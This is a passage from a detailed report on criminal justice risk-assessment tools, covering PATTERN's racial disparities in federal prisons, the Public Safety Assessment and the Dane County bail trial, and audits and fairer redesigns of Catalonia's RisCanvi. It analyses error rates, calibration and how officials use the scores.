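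Even a correct formula can give wrong scores if staff apply it badly. The National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* reports that the bureau compared the risk categories its staff had calculated by hand with those from a computer program. The two differed for more than 20% of prisoners. Staff made most of their mistakes on complicated inputs such as programmes and incident reports, but they sometimes got simple ones wrong too, such as whether someone had a sex offence conviction. Staff had recorded only the final category electronically, so the researchers had to go through paper files to find out what had gone wrong.

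The bureau automated the scoring in August 2021, but at least one mismatch remained in the 2024 review. The bureau counts people on a waiting list for high school equivalency classes as already enrolled, but the researchers who tested PATTERN did not. The difference is worth 1 point on the men's general score and 3 on the women's.

### Accuracy by race and sex

The 2024 review tested version 1.3 on 40,293 people released in the year to September 2019. These are the AUCs for three years of follow-up, using each person's last score before release:

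| | Men, general | Men, violence | Women, general | Women, violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Black | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Hispanic | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Asian | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Native American | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Everyone | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.75 |

Most of these figures are good for a recidivism score. The lowest and highest figures for women are unreliable because the sample included only 248 Native American women and 96 Asian women, one of whom was arrested for violence.

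The separate tables for men and women seem to work well, whether or not a formula should use sex. On the general score, 31% of low-risk men and 34% of low-risk women reoffended, as did 59% of medium-risk men and 56% of medium-risk women. A risk category therefore corresponds to roughly the same reoffending rate for both sexes, which was not true of COMPAS scores in Broward County.

The results for race are worse. Among men who did not reoffend, the general score put 41% of Black men in the medium or high category, compared with 19% of white men. ProPublica had found a similar ratio for COMPAS, but the difference in base rates explained most of that gap. In this data, 50% of Black men and 43% of white men reoffended. If the groups had differed only in this rate, the identity that connects the error rates would give Black men a false positive rate of about 25%, rather than the observed 41%.

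Positive predictive values also differed in the same direction. Among men rated medium or high risk, 66% of Black men and 72% of white men reoffended. Northpointe could answer ProPublica by pointing out that a higher COMPAS label meant at least as much risk for Black defendants as for white ones, but the department can't say the same of PATTERN's general score for men.

### How the tests of over- and under-prediction work

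Predictive values are a rough check, because men within a category have different scores. The Institute's reviewers therefore compared people with the same score, using much the same regression that Flores and colleagues had used on COMPAS. For Black and white prisoners it is

log-odds of reoffending = a + b × score + c × (1 if Black, 0 if white)

If c is zero, Black and white people with the same score reoffend equally often. If c is negative, Black people reoffend less often than white people with the same score, so the score over-predicts their risk relative to white people. If c is positive, the score under-predicts their risk. The reviewers also ran a version in which the gap could grow or shrink as the score rises, and found little sign that it did.

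To turn c into percentage points, the reviewers calculate each person's chance of reoffending twice with the score unchanged, once as if the person were Black and once as if the person were white. They then average the differences. The 2024 review gives these results, in which a minus sign means over-prediction:

| Compared with white people with the same score | Men, general | Men, violence | Women, general | Women, violence |
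|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | −6.6 | +4.9 | −7.9 | +1.6 |
| Hispanic | −4.3 | +1.3 | −4.4 | +0.9* |
| Asian | −9.3 | −2.1* | −9.9* | −3.3* |
| Native American | +12.5 | +1.4* | +11.1 | +2.2* |

\* Not statistically significant.

For Black men on the general score, the gap is equivalent to about 6 PATTERN points. Their odds ratio was 0.71, so c is the natural logarithm of 0.71, or −0.34. In an earlier sample of men, each point raised the odds of reoffending by about 6%, so b is about 0.058, and 0.34 divided by 0.058 is about 6. A Black man with 44 points was therefore about as likely to reoffend as a white man with 38, but PATTERN classifies the Black man as medium risk and the white man as low risk.

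Averages understate the problem near the cut-offs. The 2021 review found that about 54% of white women with a general score of 35, then the lowest medium score, would reoffend, compared with 44% of Black and Hispanic women. The average gap for those two groups in the same sample was only about 6 points.

These are all comparisons with white prisoners, so they can't show whose scores are wrong. The general score could be too high for Black men, too low for white men, or both. Because the outcome is mostly arrest, uneven policing could also hide some over-prediction or create some of the under-prediction.

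The figures for Native Americans may have a cause of this kind. Until recently, tribal reservations reportedly didn't have to send arrest records to the national police database. If someone's old arrests are missing, PATTERN gives that person too few points for criminal history. The published form shows that criminal history is an input, but not whether any arrests are missing from the records.

Over-prediction for Black men also grew while the points stayed the same. It was 0.5 percentage points among men released in 2014 and 2015 (not statistically significant), 2.1 in 2016, 3.0 in 2017 and 6.6 in 2019. The developers fitted the model to people released between 2009 and 2013, and the population has changed since. According to the counts in the two reviews, the share of men who reoffended rose from 40% to 43% among white men and fell from 55% to 50% among Black men between the 2014–15 and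 2019 groups. The Institute says changes in arrest rates may have influenced its results but can't fully explain the over-prediction for Black women, which was already present in the data used to develop the tool.

### What the department changed, and why it kept the tool

Version 1.3 fixed the faulty points, but the Institute had warned that it would neither worsen nor solve the racial differences, so the department also widened the low-risk category. For men's general scores, it adopted a range of 6 to 39 instead of the 12 to 32 proposed in the 2021 review. For women's, it adopted 8 to 38 instead of 11 to 34. Officials hoped that this would let more people earn early release and reduce the effects of racial disparities, according to The Regulatory Review's *Addressing an Algorithmic PATTERN of Bias* (2022). The invented prisoner's score of 34 after treatment and study is low under the adopted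 range but would have been medium under the proposed one.

The change probably helped many real prisoners too:

| Men's general score | Black, 2014–15 releases, proposed range | Black, 2019 releases, adopted range | White, 2014–15 releases, proposed range | White, 2019 releases, adopted range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated medium or high | 71% | 59% | 43% | 38% |
| False positive rate | 52% | 41% | 24% | 19% |
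| False negative rate | 14% | 23% | 30% | 37% |

Some of the difference may come from comparing different groups of people. The wider range lowered the false positive rate for both races, but it also missed more people who went on to reoffend. Black men's false positive rate is still about twice white men's. New cut-offs could not have fixed the over-prediction either, because they leave everyone's score unchanged.

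The Regulatory Review reported that advocates were calling for immediate action and more significant changes. The ACLU's *PATTERN Public Comment* cited both research on how bias can enter a risk score at several stages and the technical and human errors in PATTERN. Other critics asked the government to release more information about the tool. The Institute also acknowledged concerns about using criminal history as an input and arrests as the outcome. In September 2023, the bureau began working with the University of California, Berkeley, on a way to measure reconvictions instead of arrests. A year later, the Institute could not say when the reconviction data would be ready.

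The Institute gave several reasons for keeping PATTERN in the meantime. The scores predict well, and the share of men who reoffend rises steadily from 10% in the minimum-risk category to 78% in the high-risk category. The reviewers borrowed their method from the professional standards for educational tests, which don't require anyone to discard a test because it predicts differently for different groups. The Institute also cited the proofs that no score can meet every definition of fairness when base rates differ between groups.

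That last reason is weak here. The proofs allow a score to have either equal error rates or equal meaning across groups, but PATTERN's general score for men has neither.

The practical obstacles are more convincing. The reviewers tried adjusting the points for the input that contributed most to the racial differences, then repeated the process with the remaining inputs. This reduced the bias in some comparisons, but it isn't workable for five groups when the score over-predicts for some and under-predicts for others. For Black men, the general score and the violence score err in opposite directions. Separate tables for each race would probably be more accurate, and PATTERN already has separate tables for men and women. But the Institute thought using race would raise equal protection problems.

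In 2024, the Institute still called these differences its main concern about PATTERN. It had added another statistician to look for a remedy, because the Act requires disparities to be reduced as far as possible.

All the published tests so far use people who left prison before January 2020, so the reviewers calculated the PATTERN scores these people would have received. No one in the samples had earned credits because of a rating. The next review was to be the first to include people whom the bureau had actually scored, although the pandemic and the protests of 2020 may have disrupted arrests during its follow-up period. The Act requires a review every year, but the Federal Bureau of Prisons' *AG Reports on FSA* listed no PATTERN review after August 2024 when last checked, in January 2026.

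## The Public Safety Assessment: from a readable score to a judge's decision

Federal prisons apply fixed rules to a prisoner's PATTERN category, so an error in the score can move their release date. But a judge at a bail hearing can ignore a risk score. Many American courts give judges the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), whose points anyone can add up in a minute. A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested what changes when judges see the score.

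### Nine facts, three scores

Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic foundation then called the Laura and John Arnold Foundation, paid for the PSA's development. Researchers analysed 1.5 million cases from about 300 jurisdictions and chose the nine facts it uses, according to the foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016). The PSA doesn't use race or sex. Its developers wanted to avoid interviewing people in jail, so it leaves out the questions about work and housing that Virginia's pretrial tool includes.

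Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), a guide from the organisation that supports courts in using the tool, gives these points:

| Fact about the person | Missed court | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | – | 2 | – |
| Current offence is violent | – | – | 2 |
| Current offence is violent and person is 20 or younger | – | – | 1 more |
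| Another charge pending at the time of arrest | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanour conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Prior felony conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Prior conviction of either kind | 1 | – | 1 |
| One or two prior violent convictions | – | 1 | 1 |
| Three or more prior violent convictions | – | 2 | 2 |
| Missed court once in the past two years | 2 | 1 | – |
| Missed court twice or more in the past two years | 4 | 2 | – |
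| Missed court more than two years ago | 1 | – | – |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | – | 2 | – |

The first two totals convert to scores from 1 to 6, and a total of 4 or more in the last column produces a "violence flag". Suppose police arrest a 22-year-old man for shoplifting. He has another charge pending, one misdemeanour conviction and one missed court date last year. He gets 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 points for missed court, which converts to a score of 4, and 2 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 7 points for new arrest, which converts to a 5. His 2 points for violence are too few for a flag. His new-arrest score would be 4 if he were 23, or 3 if he were 22 but had no pending charge.

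A defence lawyer could object to several of these scoring rules. A pending charge adds more to the new-arrest total than any other factor, though no court has convicted the person of it. A 20-year-old with no convictions gets the violence flag if police arrest him for a violent offence while he has another charge pending, because he gets two points for the violent offence, one for his age and one for the pending charge.

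The organisation's rules of use, *PSA Requirements* (2022), forbid staff to calculate scores by hand, a practice that caused many of the errors in PATTERN categories. They also require every report to show the person's result on each of the nine facts. Someone in Loomis's position could therefore find a wrong entry and work out whether it had changed the score.

### The table that turns scores into recommendations

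The PSA produces only scores, and each jurisdiction writes its own table for turning them into recommendations, based on its laws, resources and tolerance for risk. Dane County called its table the Decision Making Framework, and Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *How the PSA Works* calls such a table a Release Conditions Matrix. The points are the same everywhere, but the recommendations can differ between jurisdictions, as Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020) explain in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*, their interim report on the trial.

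Dane County's table had four levels. The lowest was a signature bond, a signed promise to return to court. The others were cash bail of up to $500, $501 to $2,500, and more than $2,500. *Public Safety Assessment*, a leaflet by Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research on the website of Fresno County, California, gives the example of someone who scores 5 for missed court and 6 for new arrest, and whose release level is "Pretrial Services".

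The choice of table can matter as much as the points. Suppose that, of 100 people in group A, 30 have new-arrest scores of 1 to 3, 40 have a 4 or 5, and 30 have a 6. In group B the numbers are 60, 30 and 10. A county that recommends cash bail at scores of 4 or more recommends it for 70 people in group A and 40 in group B. A county that recommends it only at 6 recommends it for 30 people in group A and 10 in group B. Both counties use the same formula, with the same accuracy and calibration, so someone who read only the points couldn't tell which county would recommend cash bail for more people.

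In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) used data from the trial to estimate how bail decisions affect court attendance. They estimated that, whatever the judge decided, 67% of the people arrested in Dane County would attend court and 20% would miss it. The other 13% would attend only if the bail was high enough. Requiring high bail from 100 typical people would therefore secure 13 more appearances and burden 67 people who would have come anyway, or about five for each appearance gained.

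Whether that is worth doing depends on how bad a missed hearing is compared with an unnecessary bail order, which a judge can't work out from the nine facts. Imai and colleagues concluded that a signature bond is the best decision in the vast majority of cases unless the county considers missed hearings and new crimes much worse than unnecessary bail. This was largely true even when the county's table recommended cash. Their estimates assume that the data include everything relevant the judge knew, which is doubtful because defence lawyers sometimes also described a person's job, family and time in the county.

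### The trial in Dane County

The Access to Justice Lab at Harvard Law School ran the trial from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. A clerk numbered the cases in sequence, and staff calculated the PSA for all of them. The judge (in Dane County, a court commissioner) received a printout for even-numbered cases but not for odd-numbered ones. The printout gave the scores, the local recommendation and the facts behind them. Prosecutors didn't know the next number, so they couldn't steer cases into one group.

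Hearings usually lasted three to seven minutes. The judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the incident. The lawyers usually got the printout only minutes before the session began, so they had little time to dispute it.

Imai and colleagues analysed 1,891 cases from the first year, counting only each person's first arrest:

| | Judge without printout | Judge with printout |
|---|---|---|
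| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Signature bond | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Missed court | 29.3% | 29.7% |
| New arrest | 28.0% | 27.3% |
| New violent arrest | 5.2% | 6.3% |

The judge gave exactly 705 signature bonds in each group, but the printout did affect who got them. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compared each decision with the local table's recommendation. When the table recommended a signature bond, the judge required cash in 15% of cases without the printout and 11% with it. When the table recommended cash, the judge gave a signature bond in 57% of cases without the printout and still did so in 48% with it. These two shifts cancelled out in the total.

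*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results for all 30 months, which show a modest but statistically significant shift towards the recommendations. Among people with a new-arrest score of 5, 45% got a signature bond when the judge had the printout, compared with 58% when the judge did not. Cash bail of $500 or less made up most of the difference. Yet 28% of people in the printout group and 27% in the other group had a new arrest, a difference that chance could easily produce. The groups also did not differ significantly in violent arrests, missed hearings, days in jail or any measure of racial fairness.

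Danser and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The PSA may not have sorted people well in Dane County, where people with high risk scores for missing court did so only modestly more often than those with low scores. Bail itself may also have had little effect. They estimate that only about 5% of people would behave differently depending on the bail decision. If so, even a perfect score could have prevented few new crimes or missed hearings.

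In the interim data, the types and amounts of bail varied less when judges had the printout. Greiner and colleagues describe this effect as strong.

Publishing the formula did not ensure that judges knew it. Circuit judges could consult the printouts when they later reviewed bail, but few did. One who did, Nicholas McNamara, told the researchers that he paid little attention to the violence flag because he didn't know how it was calculated. The PSA's website explained the calculation, which fits in one column of the points table above.

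### Differences by race and sex

The first-year counts also show who received signature bonds:

| Share given a signature bond | Judge without printout | Judge with printout |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Men | 73.6% | 71.8% |
| White men | 75.9% | 73.4% |
| Non-white men | 71.3% | 70.1% |

The gap between women and men was 5.5 percentage points without the printout and 12 with it, although the PSA doesn't use sex. Among men, the racial gap was slightly smaller with the printout. But the sample included only 400 women, and chance alone could produce a change this large in the gap between the sexes.

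Imai and colleagues made a more careful comparison by estimating how each person would behave under each bail decision, then comparing the decisions for men and women who would behave alike. They consider decisions fair if such people get the same treatment. By this standard, the printout appeared to widen the existing difference between the sexes, and the change was statistically significant when they used violent arrests as the outcome. This is weak evidence, because only 109 people in the sample had such an arrest. They found no significant effect on the difference between white and non-white men.

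The final report found no change in racial fairness, although the interim report, which covers 2,262 arrests, showed a racial difference that would look alarming by itself. Among white people with the harshest recommendation, 55% got a signature bond without the printout and 34% with it, while there was no similar drop among Black people. But when Greiner and colleagues tested whether the printout had changed the ratio between the two groups, the result was not significant. They had also run so many comparisons that a few striking results were likely by chance.

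### Judge alone, score alone and both together

The trial's outcomes don't directly show whether the printout led to better decisions, because nobody sees what a person would have done under a different decision. If a judge requires cash from someone who then stays out of trouble, that person might also have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. Ben-Michael and colleagues count a decision as a false positive if the judge required cash from someone who would have caused no trouble on a signature bond, and as a false negative if the judge gave a signature bond to someone who then caused trouble.

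Random assignment makes it possible to compare the judge's errors with and without the printout. Here is a simple version of the reasoning, using the first-year counts for new arrests:

1. Researchers can count false negatives directly. Without the printout, 211 of 943 people (22.4%) got a signature bond and then had a new arrest. With it, 202 of 948 (21.3%) did.
2. They can't count false positives, but they can count the people who got a signature bond and had no new arrest. There were 494 (52.4%) without the printout and 503 (53.1%) with it.
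3. Because the groups are random, about the same share of each would have no new arrest if everyone got a signature bond. So if 0.7 points more of them got one, then 0.7 points fewer had to pay cash unnecessarily.

The printout therefore reduced the overall error rate by less than two percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues used a more refined calculation and slightly updated data, and they also found no significant improvement.

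The score never decided a case alone in the trial, so researchers could calculate only a range of possible error rates for a score-only system. Following the recommendations automatically would have produced substantially more false positives than the judge did, especially for non-white people. Which system is better depends on the relative weight given to false positives and false negatives. The judge alone did better if an unnecessary cash order is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed hearing, or at least 0.35 times as bad as a new violent arrest. The score alone was not clearly better at any weight tested, from 0.01 to 100.

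But "score alone" here means the PSA combined with Dane County's table. The table recommended cash in 36% of cases, while the judge required it in about 25%. With a more lenient table, the same points would have produced fewer unnecessary cash orders. The result reflects at least as badly on the county's policy as on the formula.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an open language model, and asked it to decide. It too was harsher than the judge, though results from a model that old are poor evidence about current models.

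In January 2020, before these results were available, the county began giving judges the PSA in every case where the defendant was in custody, and Dane County Criminal Justice Council's *End of randomization on PSA used during pre trial initial appearance* (2019) promised a review of the local table that year.

### How officials elsewhere use scores

Dane County's small effects are typical. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026) reviews the research on judges and concludes that tools like the Public Safety Assessment have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing so far.

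The effects can also vary within a state. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) describes this in Kentucky, where a reform called HB 463 made risk scores part of bail decisions. Before the reform, rural defendants were about 8 percentage points more likely to be detained than those in cities and suburbs. Rural courts responded more strongly to the law, and the gap shrank and then reversed. If the racial makeup of such regions differs, regional differences in how closely judges follow a score can change statewide racial disparities even when every judge treats Black and white defendants alike.

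In Virginia, judges changed their sentencing when they first received risk scores but later relied on them less. They also continued to consider a defendant's age, sex and race. Following the scores strictly would also have had drawbacks, including relatively longer sentences for young defendants.

*Failure to Appear and New Criminal Activity* (Ferguson, De La Cerda and Guerin, 2020) found that in Bernalillo County, New Mexico, people with stricter PSA recommendations missed court and committed new crimes more often. Judges were also more likely to grant a prosecutor's request to detain them. But the requests were not associated with missed hearings or new crimes, which suggests that prosecutors were not choosing the riskiest people.

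Child welfare offices use scores in a similar way, and researchers have been able to study the discussions there. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, in which teams decided whether to investigate 207 reports of maltreatment. Some teams saw a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the authorities would remove the child from home within two years. The workers paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they said it gave too much weight to a family's history or lacked context. High scores changed only two decisions.

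The workers mostly used the score when it matched their own judgment, though they were not hostile to the tool. If judges do the same, correcting a bias in the middle of the scale may improve the formula's test results but have little effect on anyone's case.

Other evidence shows that officials can reduce racial gaps by departing from a score. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who screened calls about child maltreatment could overrule an algorithm. They passed on reports about Black and white children for investigation at rates that differed by 9%, compared with 20% for the algorithm alone.

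Scores can also do some good. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County. When supervisors saw the score, children at the highest risk received more services and foster placements, and there were fewer later reports of maltreatment. There was no evidence that racial disparities grew. The results may differ from those in Dane County because services and foster care can protect a child, whereas bail seems to have changed few people's behaviour.

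### Fair formulas, unfair decisions and the reverse

Judges can treat defendants unequally even when the formula that scores them passes every fairness test. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white defendants have the same score, and 20 in each group would be arrested again. The local table recommends release for all 200, but the judge requires cash bail from 30 of the Black defendants and 10 of the white ones. An audit of the formula would not detect this disparity because it comes entirely from the judge's decisions.

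Officials can instead correct for a score's faults, as the Allegheny County staff did to some extent. In Dane County, the judge spared many non-white people the unnecessary cash bail that the local table recommended. An auditor who examined only the recommendations would have overestimated the harm to these people.

A judge's unaided decisions are harder to inspect than a score, so removing scores would not necessarily make courts fairer. Nobody can look up how much weight a judge gives to a pending charge, or check whether that weight is the same for Black and white defendants. Eiermann and colleagues had to use videotapes to study how officials combine a score with their own judgement, and they note that researchers rarely get to observe or record this.

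The Dane County trial suggests a way to use scores to audit judges. Staff calculated the PSA for every case, including those in which the judge never saw it, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could identify 195 people in the group without printouts who got signature bonds when the table recommended cash. A court could permanently calculate scores without showing them to the judge, then compare how the judge treats people of different races with the same score. A gap would justify a closer look but wouldn't prove bias, because the judge also reads the police account and hears from the lawyers, and the PSA's nine facts include neither.

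## RisCanvi in Catalonia: different formulas, similar predictions

An agency replacing its risk score can usually choose among many formulas that predict about equally well. To study how much that choice matters, Singh and Castillo built 78 possible replacements for RisCanvi, the score Catalan prisons have used since 2009, and compared their predictions for the same prisoners.

### Five scores, three of them set by hand

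Catalonia's 13 prisons held 9,583 people, according to *El número de presos en Catalunya crece casi un 25%* (Castaño, 2026). Staff interview each prisoner, officially every six months, and fill in 43 items. Twenty are classed as fixed, such as age at the first offence, and 23 can change, such as drug dependence. The software then rates five risks as low, medium or high: self-harm, violence in prison, breaking the terms of the sentence, violent reoffending and reoffending of any kind. A ten-item version determines who needs the full assessment.

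Only two of the five scores come from a logistic regression, according to Dribia Data Research's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), an audit that drew on the Catalan justice department's own data and code. These are the scores for general reoffending and for breaking a sentence. Experts chose the points for the other three in 2010. The short version of the score for violence in prison is small enough to print:

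| Fact about the prisoner | Points |
|---|---|
| Serving a sentence, not awaiting trial | −3 |
| History of violence | 3 |
| Behaviour problems in prison | 3 |
| Drug or alcohol problems | 3 |
| Lack of money | 2 |
| *High risk* | *5 or more* |

A man who is awaiting trial and has a history of violence gets 3 points, which is low risk. If he is also poor, he gets 5, which is high risk. Anyone who sees the table can object to poverty raising his score, but the department had not published the code.

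The formulas also differ in whether they use protected attributes. *Enhancing a Recidivism Prediction Tool With Machine Learning* (Karimi-Haghighi and Castillo, 2021) reports that the violent-reoffending score uses 23 of the 43 items plus sex and nationality, while the general score uses 14 items and neither attribute. Checking whether a formula includes a protected attribute, which was at issue in Loomis's case, therefore gives different results for the two scores.

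### What the outside audits found

To test the general score, Dribia Data Research applied the current formula to people released in 2015 and checked who had reoffended by 2020. The error rates depend heavily on how one treats the medium rating:

| Ratings counted as predicting reoffending | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| High only | 6% | 81% |
| Medium or high | 17% | 63% |

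When only high ratings counted as positive, the false positive rate for foreigners was 0.56 times the rate for Spanish nationals. Karimi-Haghighi and Castillo had also found a lower rate for foreigners in older data, though the gap was small for the general score.

The auditors treated any ratio outside 0.8 to 1.2 as a sign of bias. They still reported no serious discriminatory bias in the full version, because the gap favored foreigners, the group they had set out to protect. An auditor who counts gaps in either direction would have to report it. In the ten-item version, foreigners who went on to reoffend were 1.9 times as likely to get a low rating as Spaniards who did.

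These comparisons assume that recorded reoffending matches actual reoffending. Gemma Ubasart, the former Catalan justice minister, argues in a Crític interview (*Gemma Ubasart*, 2026) that foreigners are sent to prison more easily for smaller offences. If she is right, returns to prison overstate foreigners' reoffending relative to Spaniards', and some ratings of foreigners look correct only because the courts treated those foreigners more harshly.

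A second audit, Eticas' *Automating (In)Justice*, was much more critical. The company used interviews and public data instead of the department's code. It judged RisCanvi unreliable and unfair, and reported that staff change the tool's result in fewer than 5% of cases. In *Algorithm used in Catalan prisons has 'substantial deficiencies,' audit finds* (Desmarais, 2024), Antonio Andrés Pueyo, who led the team that designed RisCanvi, objected that the tool had changed a lot since 2015, the year of Eticas' data, and that officials can move the cut-offs to trade one kind of error for the other.

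The first objection doesn't explain the missed reoffenders, because Dribia Data Research tested the newer formula and still found that 81% of reoffenders had no high rating. The second objection is correct and affects how to read the comparison with new models below.

Even when staff change a rating, the original can still be used against the prisoner. Singh and Castillo cite reports of prosecutors who opposed parole by quoting a high computed score, although the prison's team had lowered it and explained why.

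### From legal rules to labels

Retraining RisCanvi requires knowing who reoffended, which is harder than looking up who came back. Courts are slow, so some people finish a sentence and later return to prison for a crime they committed before it. Officials used to sort out such cases by hand, and did so too rarely to keep the training data current. Singh and Castillo wrote an algorithm that does it from the prison database:

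1. Skip any case that belongs to the sentence the person has just finished.
2. If a case ended in a conviction, find the earliest crime in it that took place after the release.
3. If a court ordered preventive detention instead, use the date of detention.
4. Label the person a reoffender if any of these dates falls within five years of release.

Someone who left prison in March 2012 does not count as a reoffender if he returns in 2013 for a burglary he committed in 2010. He does count as one if he commits a burglary in January 2017 and goes to prison for it in 2019.

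Researchers at the justice department checked samples of the labels and explained each mistake, and Singh and Castillo revised the rules until no mistakes remained. The algorithm then reproduced the official labels for every release from 2010 to 2015. They also applied it to later years, which brought the total to 17,542 labelled releases, 17 times as many as in RisCanvi's current training data. Of the people released, 39% reoffended. The rate was 50% for those under 30 and 36% for older people. It was 42% for foreigners and 37% for Spaniards. Only 655 of the releases were of women.

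The labels are more consistent than hand-made ones and avoid the problem of counting arrests, but they still depend on whom the police catch and whom the courts imprison.

### Points that progress can't raise

Singh and Castillo used SLIM, which searches for the best table of whole-number points. They coded every item so that a worse answer has a higher value, and added a rule that points can't be negative. Overcoming a drug problem or gaining a qualification can therefore never raise a prisoner's total.

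Their claim that this ensures progress lowers the score is slightly too strong, because SLIM can give an item zero points, and progress on that item then changes nothing. The rule also doesn't exclude items that a reader might want to remove. The 43 items include lack of money, a criminal record in the family of origin, and the distance between home and prison, and SLIM may give points to any of them.

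### Searching for the smallest gap

The next step was to look for tables that are nearly as accurate but spread their errors more evenly. The groups are combinations of age (under 30 or not), sex and nationality. For each table, the search calculates

FPR gap = highest false positive rate in any group − lowest in any group

FNR gap = highest false negative rate in any group − lowest in any group

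and then minimises

max(FPR gap, FNR gap), subject to: error ≤ error of the starting table + ε

Here the error is an average that gives reoffenders and non-reoffenders equal weight, and ε, which ranges from 0.01 to 0.05, is the margin that defines the Rashomon set. If three groups have false positive rates of 20%, 28% and 35%, and false negative rates of 30%, 22% and 40%, the gaps between the highest and lowest rates are 15 and 18 points, and the search tries to reduce the larger gap. Tracking only the highest and lowest rates keeps the problem manageable, because eight groups form 28 pairs to compare but have only eight rates of each kind.

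The objective here is equal error rates, so the arithmetic from the COMPAS dispute applies. If people under 30 and older people both had a false positive rate of 28% and a false negative rate of 31%, given the reoffending rates above, 71% of the younger people labelled high risk would reoffend, compared with 58% of the older ones.

Singh and Castillo tested the results on the 1,881 people released in 2019. "Balanced accuracy" is the average of the share of reoffenders the model identifies and the share of non-reoffenders it clears. The last row shows a policy, explained later, that combines many of the new tables.

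| Tested on 2019 releases | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate | FPR gap | FNR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi | 71.5% | 55.3% | 5.2% | 84.3% | 7.5 | 15.0 |
| CatBoost | 63.6% | 70.7% | 46.6% | 12.1% | 11.4 | 5.4 |
| SLIM | 64.6% | 70.0% | 43.0% | 17.0% | 2.5 | 5.9 |
| Lowest-risk policy | 71.2% | 70.6% | 27.8% | 31.1% | 0.5 | 5.9 |

RisCanvi missed 84% of the people who reoffended. Its accuracy looks respectable only because 71% of people didn't reoffend.

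Part of this failure comes from the cut-off, as Andrés Pueyo's reply implies. In the audit's figures, counting medium as well as high ratings raises RisCanvi's balanced accuracy from 56% to 60%, still well below 70%, though the audit covered a different year. Karimi-Haghighi and Castillo compared AUCs, which don't depend on a cut-off, and found only a small advantage for a newly trained regression over RisCanvi's general score (0.73 against 0.70). The new models probably rank prisoners better, but by less than the false negative rates suggest.

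Dribia Data Research recommended replacing RisCanvi with CatBoost, a method that adds up the predictions of many decision trees. CatBoost is open source, but its models are much more complex than a points table. The SLIM tables had almost exactly the same balanced accuracy as CatBoost, so on this evidence, Catalonia would gain very little by giving up a formula that people can read.

### How a gap of 30 points became 2.5

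SLIM's tables had a false positive gap of 30.1 percentage points on the training data and 2.5 on the 2019 releases. The scoring was the same both times, so the difference must come from the people or from what staff recorded about them.

The two samples are certainly unlike each other:

| | Did not reoffend | Reoffended |
|---|---|---|
| Training, released 2010–2014 | about 4,580 | about 3,600 |
| Training, released 2015–2018 | none | 1,958 |
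| Test, released 2019 | about 1,340 | about 550 |

The training sample has no non-reoffenders from 2015 to 2018 because nobody could confirm by 2019 that those people had stayed out for five years. Reoffenders make up 55% of the training sample and 29% of the test sample.

That imbalance can't explain the change directly, because the false positive rate is calculated only from non-reoffenders. Deleting all 1,958 extra people and keeping the same points would leave the training gap at 30.1. The non-reoffenders themselves must differ between the two samples. Those in the training sample all left prison between 2010 and 2014, while those in the test sample all left in 2019.

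The imbalance may have mattered indirectly, by affecting which items got points in SLIM. Everyone in the training sample from 2015 to 2018 reoffended, so anything staff recorded more often in those years looks like a sign of reoffending. If staff began noting impulsivity more thoroughly in 2015, for example, SLIM would give it points. Few non-reoffenders from 2010 to 2014 would have those points, but many from 2019 would. SLIM's overall false positive rate did rise, from 26% in training to 43% in the test. RisCanvi's rate also rose, from 2.9% to 5.2%, although it was not trained on this sample, which suggests the recorded answers of non-reoffenders really had got worse. If SLIM's increase fell mainly on groups it had rarely labelled high risk before, the gap would close.

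This is a guess. Singh and Castillo also tried training only on the years with complete follow-up and report lower accuracy, but they don't give the gaps, which would have helped test this guess. The make-up of the samples also can't be the full explanation, because the gaps of other models changed differently on the same people. CatBoost's gap fell only from 17.8 to 11.4 points, and RisCanvi's grew from 4.9 to 7.5.

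Luck probably also helped keep the gaps small. If women made up the same share of releases in 2019 as in the full dataset, the test sample included about 70 of them, of whom perhaps 45 did not reoffend. With so few people, a model that treated men and women identically would typically show a gap of around 7 points by chance. Even between Spaniards and foreigners, the typical chance gap is 2 or 3 points. The largest gap across all the groups was 2.5 points, which is smaller than one would expect even from a model that treated every group identically. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) reports the same difficulty with data on 4,652 young offenders in Catalonia, where uncertainty in the small test groups made it nearly impossible to say anything reliable about fairness.

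The shrinking gap also makes it hard to tell whether the search for fairer tables would help future prisoners. On the training data, the search and the lowest-risk policy together cut the false positive gap from 30.1 to 14.2 points. In the test year, plain SLIM had almost no false positive gap to remove, and the larger of its two gaps was 5.9 points with or without the search.

### Seventy-eight tables that mostly agree

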